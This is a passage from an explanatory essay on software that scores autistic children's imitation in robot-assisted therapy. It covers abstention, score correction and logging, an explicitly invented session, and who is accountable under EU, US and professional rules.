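Suppose the software abstains on the 12 of 60 attempts it is least certain about, and that it would have scored five of them wrong. The other 48 scores contain 5.5 errors, so the software's error rate falls from 17.5% to about 11.5%. The therapist removes nearly half the errors by judging only 12 attempts. These figures are invented, and the benefit would be smaller if the software were often confident when wrong.

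The probabilities are useful only if they are *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the attempts given a 0.7 probability of being a wave are waves. A clinic would have to check this for each child, because the software may give a low, stiff wave a probability near zero, and in that case it will not abstain.

The blank scores must also stay in the calculation. Suppose a child waves successfully in 14 of 20 attempts. The software abstains on ten low waves, nine of which were successful, and correctly scores the other ten. A chart that leaves out the blanks will show five successes in ten, or 50%, when the child's true rate is 70%. The chart is wrong even though every score is correct, because it omits the attempts that were hardest to read. A person has to fill in the blanks, or the chart should show how many there are.

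Abstention has a practical drawback, since doctors in primary care who used Canvas Dx had to assess nearly half the children without a definite result from it. Constantly flashing doubtful scores during a robot session would also distract the therapist. She does not need to know that the software was 55% sure of the fourth wave while she is watching the fifth, so the interface should save most of these scores for the review afterwards.

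### Correcting scores as easily as actions

DREAM's screen let the supervisor replace the robot's next action but had no documented way to correct a score. Separate controls for the score and the action would fix this, and the software would no longer have to infer why the supervisor intervened. A therapist who thinks a boy waved can change his score to a success, and NAO will praise him. If she wants NAO to encourage him after a real failure, she can change the action and leave the score alone.

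When a therapist corrects a score, the software must also update everything that depends on it, including the difficulty of the next exercise, the progress chart and any data the software learns from. Otherwise the number on her screen will change, but the child will stay at a level he has already mastered.

If a therapist can change a score with one tap, she can also change it for bad reasons. She may be fond of the child, or want to show that her work is effective. She may also have a financial motive. One therapist interviewed by Elbeleidy and colleagues said that insurers require an updated treatment plan every four to six months, and the researchers explain that insurers want evidence that therapy is working. Corrections should therefore add a new score without deleting the old one. A tap should be enough during the session, but changing a score days later could require a short reason,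 which would deter casual changes without making honest ones difficult.

### Recording who decided

A score in a chart looks the same whether a therapist watched the attempt or the software filled it in while she was helping another child. Elbeleidy and colleagues recommended that notes show who wrote them and what role that person has in the child's life. The log could likewise show who or what produced each score, whether anyone reviewed it, and whether the reviewer watched the attempt live or on video.

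When a robot carries out a proposed action because the supervisor did nothing, as DREAM's robot did, the log should record "no response" rather than approval. It should also distinguish the operator from the therapist. In R2C3's sessions, the adult with the tablet was not one of the two leading the group, so that person's choices might not have reflected what the leaders saw.

These entries help whoever takes over the child's therapy. A new therapist who finds that 180 of 200 scores had no human review knows to test the skill herself before relying on the scores. The software can fill in the log automatically, so keeping it takes almost no time. However, managers could use it to monitor staff, for example by demanding that everyone review every score. Therapists under that pressure might open clips without watching them, and the log would show reviews that never took place.

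### Letting carers see and contest the record

One interviewee in *Beyond the Session* deliberately talked to teachers and administrators because each saw a different side of the child. Elbeleidy and colleagues recommended shared notes for this reason. They also wrote a story about an ideal system in which parents and teachers leave comments and a parent can read the therapist's latest evaluation. The parent in the story is delighted with the results, so the story does not cover what should happen if a parent disagrees.

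In that case, the parent needs to see the clip, the scoring rule and the name of whoever made the decision. She should be able to dispute a score and explain why, but not overwrite it, since she may be just as hopeful of progress as the therapist and may not know that someone nudged the child's elbow. The disputed score could stay out of the progress chart until the therapist has answered. An older child could use the same function to say that he had not understood the cue.

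Letting parents contest scores would take more of the therapist's time than any of the other choices if they contested many. Some parents would never look at the record, because they lack time or find the clips upsetting. A short summary with two or three clips would suit most families better than a list of 60 attempts. The clinic should still ask parents who do not use the app about life at home, so that the record does not depend on who has time to log in.

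### A ten-minute session

The following session and software are invented. A six-year-old boy is learning to copy NAO's wave. The therapist sits beside him with a tablet, and two cameras record him from the front and the side.

The first screen shows the plan. The therapist wrote the scoring rule herself. To score, the boy must raise a hand to chest height and move the hand or fingers within eight seconds, without physical help. She will consider a new goal once he has waved at least seven times out of ten in three consecutive sessions. He waved seven and eight times in the last two. Below the plan is his mother's note from this morning that he slept badly.

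After a minute, the therapist opens the session screen. It has three large buttons for scoring ("waved", "no wave" and "missed it") and one for pausing the robot. The software's scores are hidden. NAO waves and plays "Do this", and its response depends on the button she taps. If she taps "missed it" or nothing, NAO says "Let's do another one", which neither praises nor corrects the boy.

On the third attempt, the child raises his hand to his chest and opens and closes his fingers. A toy box hides his hand from the front camera, but the therapist can see it. She taps "waved", and NAO praises him at once. The software, which uses only the front camera, gives a wave a probability of 0.1, low enough that it scores "no wave" instead of abstaining.

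In the fourth minute, NAO has just started another wave when the boy covers his ears. The therapist presses pause. The software logs the attempt as interrupted and leaves it out of the count, and NAO stays still until the boy is ready. During one of the next few attempts, the therapist misses a wave because she is bending down to pick up a toy. During another, her sleeve blocks the front camera, so the software does not assess the attempt.

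By the eighth minute, the boy has completed ten attempts and is playing with the toy box. The review screen opens with the three attempts that lack two matching scores and one randomly chosen attempt on which the scores agree. It plays each clip from both cameras before showing the scores.

| Attempts | Therapist | Software | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 7, 10 | Waved | Waved | Waved |
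| 2, 5, 6 | No wave | No wave | No wave |
| 3 | Waved | No wave | Waved |
| 8 | Missed it | Waved | Waved |
| 9 | Waved | Undecided | Waved |

For attempt 3, the side camera shows the boy's fingers moving. The therapist confirms her score and selects "hand hidden from camera" as the reason. The software's "no wave" stays in the log and counts towards the software's error rate for this boy, but the progress chart uses only the final score. For attempt 8, she watches the wave she missed and accepts the software's score. The four clips take her about a minute.

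The next screen shows the chart, with today's total of seven waves in ten attempts. If the software's score for attempt 3 had stood, the total would have been six, and the boy would have had to restart his run of three sessions. The space for the progress judgement is blank because the software does not propose one.

In the last minute, the boy's mother comes in and looks at the clips with the therapist. The randomly chosen clip shows attempt 5, which both the therapist and the software scored as "no wave". His mother hears him say "ba" and explains that this is how he says goodbye at home. The therapist leaves the score unchanged, because the exercise was to copy a movement, and adds the explanation to the record under his mother's name. She then writes in her progress judgement that he can copy NAO's wave and will next practise saying goodbye to his grandmother, with either a wave or "ba"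 counting as a success.

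## Who answers for the assessment in law and professional rules

A therapist who signs a judgement of a child's progress may be vouching for hundreds of trial scores that software produced and nobody checked. Most laws and professional codes still hold a person or an institution responsible for the judgement. They differ on which one, and on whether that person must have been able to find an error in the scores.

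In an invented case, a public school uses a robot to practise imitation with a seven-year-old autistic boy. An aide often nudges his elbow to help him start waving, but the software does not detect the nudges and counts these attempts as successes. It records 16 successes in 20 attempts, although he manages only 7 without help. The school psychologist approves the progress report without opening any of the video clips. A committee reads in the report that the boy has mastered imitation and cuts his one-to-one support from ten hours a week to four.

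### The same robot in a school and in a clinic

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* interpret "emotions" broadly, so a school may not use AI to infer pupils' interest, attention or motivation from their faces, voices or movements. The ban covers public and private schools, pupils of any age, and apps that a school requires its pupils to use online.

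The EU ban on inferring emotions in schools does not cover detecting movements. Software may record that a child is smiling, but not infer that he is happy. It may also track where he looks if it infers no emotion from this. The DREAM project's software estimated engagement, motivation and performance, and in an EU school only the estimate of performance would clearly be lawful. A robot that repeats its cue when a child looks away is harder to classify. Responding to gaze is allowed, but if the manufacturer advertises this as "attention detection", the robot may appear to fall under the ban.

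The medical exception is narrow. The European Commission's guidelines limit therapeutic use to medical devices with a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. The use must also be strictly necessary, and nobody may reuse the data for another purpose. The guidelines permit helping students with autism, but according to a footnote this means helping them understand other people's emotions, whereas a therapy robot reads the child's own. Even if the robot's manufacturer obtained a medical CE mark, the school could not pass its readings of a boy's mood to the committee that sets his support hours.

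A clinic may use the same robot to recognise the child's emotions. According to the Commission, the ban does not cover care robots or practitioners' use of emotion recognition during an examination. The Act treats such systems as *high-risk*, so they are legal but subject to special duties.

The Commission justifies the stricter rule in schools on the grounds that pupils have little power to refuse and that the science of emotion recognition is doubtful. The second reason applies equally to clinics, because a child's face is no easier to read there. The difference between the two settings therefore has to rest on pupils' limited power to refuse and on what a school might do with a reading of their emotions. A hospital therapist who brings her robot into a classroom is a borderline case, because she provides health care but the child is there as a pupil.

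None of this protects the boy in the example. The software misjudged a movement, and the ban does not cover movements.

### When a scoring robot counts as high-risk

*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (Mondaq, 2026) describes two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The system can be a product that already needs an independent safety check, or a safety component of one, or it can have a use that appears on a list of sensitive uses. In education, these uses include determining access, evaluating learning outcomes and monitoring students during assessments, according to *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (datalawgy).

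It is unclear whether a robot that teaches a boy to wave counts as a high-risk AI system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) contain examples that support either answer. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) reports that a language-learning app is not high-risk if it does not lead to accreditation, whereas a system that decides school admission is. Learning to wave does not lead to accreditation, but a score that determines a disabled child's support has serious consequences for the child.

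Whether the robot counts as high-risk depends mainly on the purpose the manufacturer gives in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A robot described as a way to track learning and guide decisions about support is probably high-risk, while one described as a game probably is not.

A school that uses the log from a robot's game to set support hours may make the robot high-risk under the EU AI Act, even if the robot was not sold to measure progress. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that an organisation can take on the duties of a *provider*, normally the developer, just by using a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose. A provider must assess the product's risks, compile technical documentation, declare that the product conforms to the rules and register it in an EU database. Few schools could do this, so a school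 may be safer buying a robot that openly claims to measure progress than adapting one that does not.

Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that, under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not remove high-risk status, so the psychologist's approval does not change the classification. A manufacturer also cannot avoid this status by selling the scoring program and the progress chart separately, since the Commission would assess them as one system. The Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only prepare material for a human assessment. But this exemption does not cover profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's behaviour, health or similar traits, and a chart of one child's abilities very likely qualifies as profiling.

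Whether medical device law applies also depends on the manufacturer's stated purpose. The EU's 2017 regulation covers software intended to diagnose, monitor or treat a disease or disability. If the software provides information for decisions about diagnosis or therapy, an independent body must usually assess it before sale, and that requirement also makes the software high-risk under the AI Act. A company could therefore need an independent assessment to sell a scoring program to clinics for therapy, but not to sell the same program to schools as a game.

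The robot's body may come under another law. An amendment in 2026 moved most AI duties for machines into the EU's machinery regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). Software that stops the robot's arm before it hits a child could therefore fall under different rules from software that scores the child's wave.

### What an overseer must be able to do, and from when

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the school, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

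These duties would reveal weaknesses that a signature hides. A screen like DREAM's, with no documented way to correct a score during the session, would probably fall short of Article 14 if the scores affected a child's support, because the supervisor could not reverse them.

In the boy's case, who is at fault depends on why the check failed. If the software showed the psychologist only a total, she could not have discovered the nudges, and the provider's design is mainly at fault. If it offered clips but the school gave her five minutes to approve 30 reports, the school failed to organise proper oversight. If she had both the clips and the time, she failed to do her job. The Act's duties would still fall on the provider and the school, so her personal responsibility would come from employment law and her profession's rules.

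The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and set later dates for some systems already in use.

| System | High-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| New, with a listed use such as evaluating learning outcomes | From 2 December 2027 |
| New, and high-risk as a regulated product such as a medical device | From 2 August 2028 |
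| Already in use, intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Already in use elsewhere, such as in a private clinic | Only after a significant change in design |

If the boy's school bought its robot this year, it could have until August 2030 to comply. A private school with the same robot might never have to comply, as long as nobody changed the design significantly. A manufacturer may retrain a scoring program several times a year, though, and it is unclear how much retraining counts as a significant change.

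The Omnibus also weakened a duty that applies to every AI system. Schools and clinics previously had to ensure that staff understood the AI they used, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. But the Omnibus also allows deployers to process sensitive data, such as a diagnosis, when this is strictly necessary to detect bias. A clinic could then check whether its software scores autistic girls less accurately than boys.

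### How a human signature can remove a protection

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions include decisions authorised by a law that also protects the person's interests. The regulation's preamble states that such decisions should not concern children.

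Losing six hours of support a week is significant, but the school will argue that the decision was not solely automated, because a psychologist approved the report and a committee voted. Human involvement of this kind can take a decision out of Article 22 of the GDPR, though it does not take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk rules.

The boy's parents have two replies. European data protection authorities have said that the human involvement must be meaningful, so merely passing on the machine's result is not enough. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. If the committee always cuts support when the chart shows mastery, the parents could argue that the software made the decision when it produced the score. Their argument would be weak if the committee had also read the teacher's notes and watched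 the boy in class. A log of who reviewed which scores would be important evidence for either side.

In a 2022 case on screening airline passengers, which the European Commission discusses in its guidelines, the Court described more fully what a human check involves. It required a person to review each positive match individually, using objective criteria, to find false positives. No court has to apply that standard to a school report, but the comparison is useful because the psychologist did not look for false positives at all.

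The parents may do better with a simpler rule in the GDPR, which requires the school to keep accurate data and lets people demand the correction of errors. "Sixteen successes without help" is false, but correcting it would not restore the boy's hours. The family would have to challenge the committee's decision under national education law to get them back.

### The United States: devices, therapy and schools

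The FDA authorises each device for a specific purpose, called its *intended use*, and this is how it keeps diagnosis with clinicians. It authorised Canvas Dx as an aid to diagnosis for health care providers, not as a stand-alone diagnostic device. EarliPoint is also a tool to help qualified clinicians. A company that marketed either product as a replacement for the clinician would go beyond its authorisation.

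This formally leaves the final decision to the clinician, but it cannot ensure that she reaches it independently. The FDA regulates what manufacturers may sell and claim, but generally not how a clinician weighs the result. Its authorisations of these two products also do not cover progress scores from a classroom robot. If a company sells such a robot only for teaching, the FDA may never review it.

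Illinois regulates the use of AI in therapy directly. Its Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect on 1 August 2025. A licensed professional may not allow AI to:

- make independent therapeutic decisions;
- interact directly with clients in therapeutic communication;
- produce recommendations or treatment plans that the professional has not reviewed and approved;
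- detect emotions or mental states.

AI may help keep records and track progress in anonymised data, subject to the professional's review. If a session is recorded, the client or a legal representative must first give written consent to the use of AI. The professional keeps "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use". Each violation can cost up to $10,000.

The Act would make most robot therapy with AI difficult. Under the Act, therapeutic communication includes non-verbal interaction and "behavioral feedback", which could describe a robot that praises a child for waving. AI may write a treatment plan if a therapist approves it, but the Act has no such exception for AI that communicates directly with the child. An autonomous robot might therefore break the law even when a therapist supervises it, while a robot that speaks only the sentences a therapist selects would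 probably be lawful.

The rule on progress tracking is just as hard to apply. A chart of one boy's waves is useful only if staff know which boy it describes, so it can hardly be anonymous. A company could argue that the scores are ordinary client records, which AI is allowed to help prepare.

Illinois and the EU restrict emotion detection in almost opposite settings. The EU allows a robot to detect a child's emotions in a clinic but not in a school, whereas Illinois bars licensed therapists from letting AI do so in therapy but does not regulate teaching as such. It is uncertain whether imitation practice at school counts as therapy, since the Illinois Act covers services that "diagnose, treat, or improve" mental or behavioural health. The Act names clinical psychologists but not school psychologists, speech-language pathologists or behaviour analysts, who would have to fall under its general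 category of other authorised professionals.

The Act's supporters wanted to protect jobs as well as patients, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025). That helps explain why the Act bans some uses outright, however accurate the software might become. An amending bill in the Illinois General Assembly included a limited exemption for research, which could matter for trials of therapy robots.

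Other states have set different limits. Nevada, which acted shortly before Illinois, bars public schools from using AI to perform the mental health duties of school counsellors, psychologists and social workers. California has since prohibited AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. This rule governs how a product is presented, so it would not help a family dispute a score.

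An older federal law, the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, is more useful to the boy than any of these. It applies whether a person or a machine made the assessment. A school district may not base a decision about a child's educational programme on a single measure alone. Before cutting support, it must notify the parents in writing and describe each assessment it relied on. Parents who disagree with an evaluation can request an independent one at public expense, and the district must either pay for it or contest the request at a hearing. Parents can also challenge the cut itself, and the child normally keeps his existing support until the dispute ends.

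The parents would only have to show that the district's decision was wrong or broke the rules. They would not have to prove whether the error came from the software, the psychologist or the aide, so the district would be answerable even if nobody could explain how the software works.

### What the professions expect

Professional bodies mostly place responsibility on the individual practitioner. The Australian Psychological Society's *Use AI in practice* states that psychologists remain fully responsible for their services, including any output that technology generates. An academic quoted there warns that some AI note-taking programs now suggest next steps for a client, which can lead clinicians to rely on them and "blur accountability".

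The American Psychological Association published guidance on AI in June 2025. Ethical Psychology's *Ethical Guidance for AI in the Professional Practice of Health Service Psychology* (2025) summarises the main duties as protecting patients' safety and privacy, promoting equity and staying competent. In *Applying APA's Ethical Guidance for AI Use*, Gleason considers the guidance a useful starting point, particularly for psychologists who practise alone, but asks how it applies in other care settings.

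That question is central to the boy's case. A psychologist in solo practice chooses her software, decides how long to spend on each report and can stop using a program she distrusts, while a school psychologist may control none of these things. She can still refuse to sign, but if refusing makes 30 children's reviews late, her employer has made it very hard for her to be careful.

The rules for related professions are less specific to AI but have similar effects. The ethics code of the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association requires members to evaluate the effectiveness of the technology they use. The code for certified behaviour analysts makes them responsible for ensuring that data are collected correctly and for using the data to decide whether to continue, change or end a service. A behaviour analyst supervising the boy's programme would therefore have had to ask how the software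 treated prompted attempts, because separating prompted from independent responses is a basic part of her work.

Licensing boards can discipline only the people they license. The aide who nudged the boy's elbow and the engineers who wrote the scoring program are probably not licensed. If professional rules were the only ones that applied, the psychologist could be the only person penalized for an error that several people contributed to.

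### Whether a person can answer for a measurement she did not make

| Rules | Who answers for the boy's lost support | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, once its duties apply | Provider for the design, school for oversight | Whether the robot is high-risk, and whether the school became its provider |
| GDPR | School | Whether the committee relied on the score so heavily that the decision was automated |
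| Medical device rules, EU and US | Manufacturer | Whether scoring a school exercise has a medical purpose |
| Illinois Act | Psychologist, and possibly the company or school | Whether the lessons are therapy, and whether a school psychologist is covered |
| US special education law | School district | How much other evidence the district needed |
| Professional codes | Psychologist | How far she answers for software she did not choose |

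None of these regimes treats the machine as answerable. A 2026 work group of the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy gives a reason that does not depend on accuracy. It argues that a model has "nothing at stake in what happens next", however complete its record of the patient. A psychologist can lose her licence, and a school can lose a case. The psychologist can also meet the boy's parents, admit the mistake and ask the committee to reconsider.

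Whoever signs an assessment should not necessarily answer for everything in it. A paediatrician can rely on a blood test because the laboratory checks its equipment and reports known error rates, but nobody had measured how the robot's software scores a child when someone nudges the child's elbow. The psychologist could fairly answer for approving a report without looking at the clips, but not for an error she had no way of finding through the software or its documentation.

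Dividing responsibility in this way lets each party blame another. The manufacturer may argue that it told schools in its manual to mark assisted attempts, and the school may reply that the button was hard to find. It therefore makes sense to hold the school responsible to the family first, as US special education law does, and let the school recover its costs from the manufacturer if the product was faulty. The school made the decision, holds the records and can restore the boy's support the next day.

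Compensation is less certain. The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product and covers products sold from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. Losing months of support would not count unless it made the boy ill, so his family would have to rely on national law on negligence or public services, even if everyone agreed that the software was defective.
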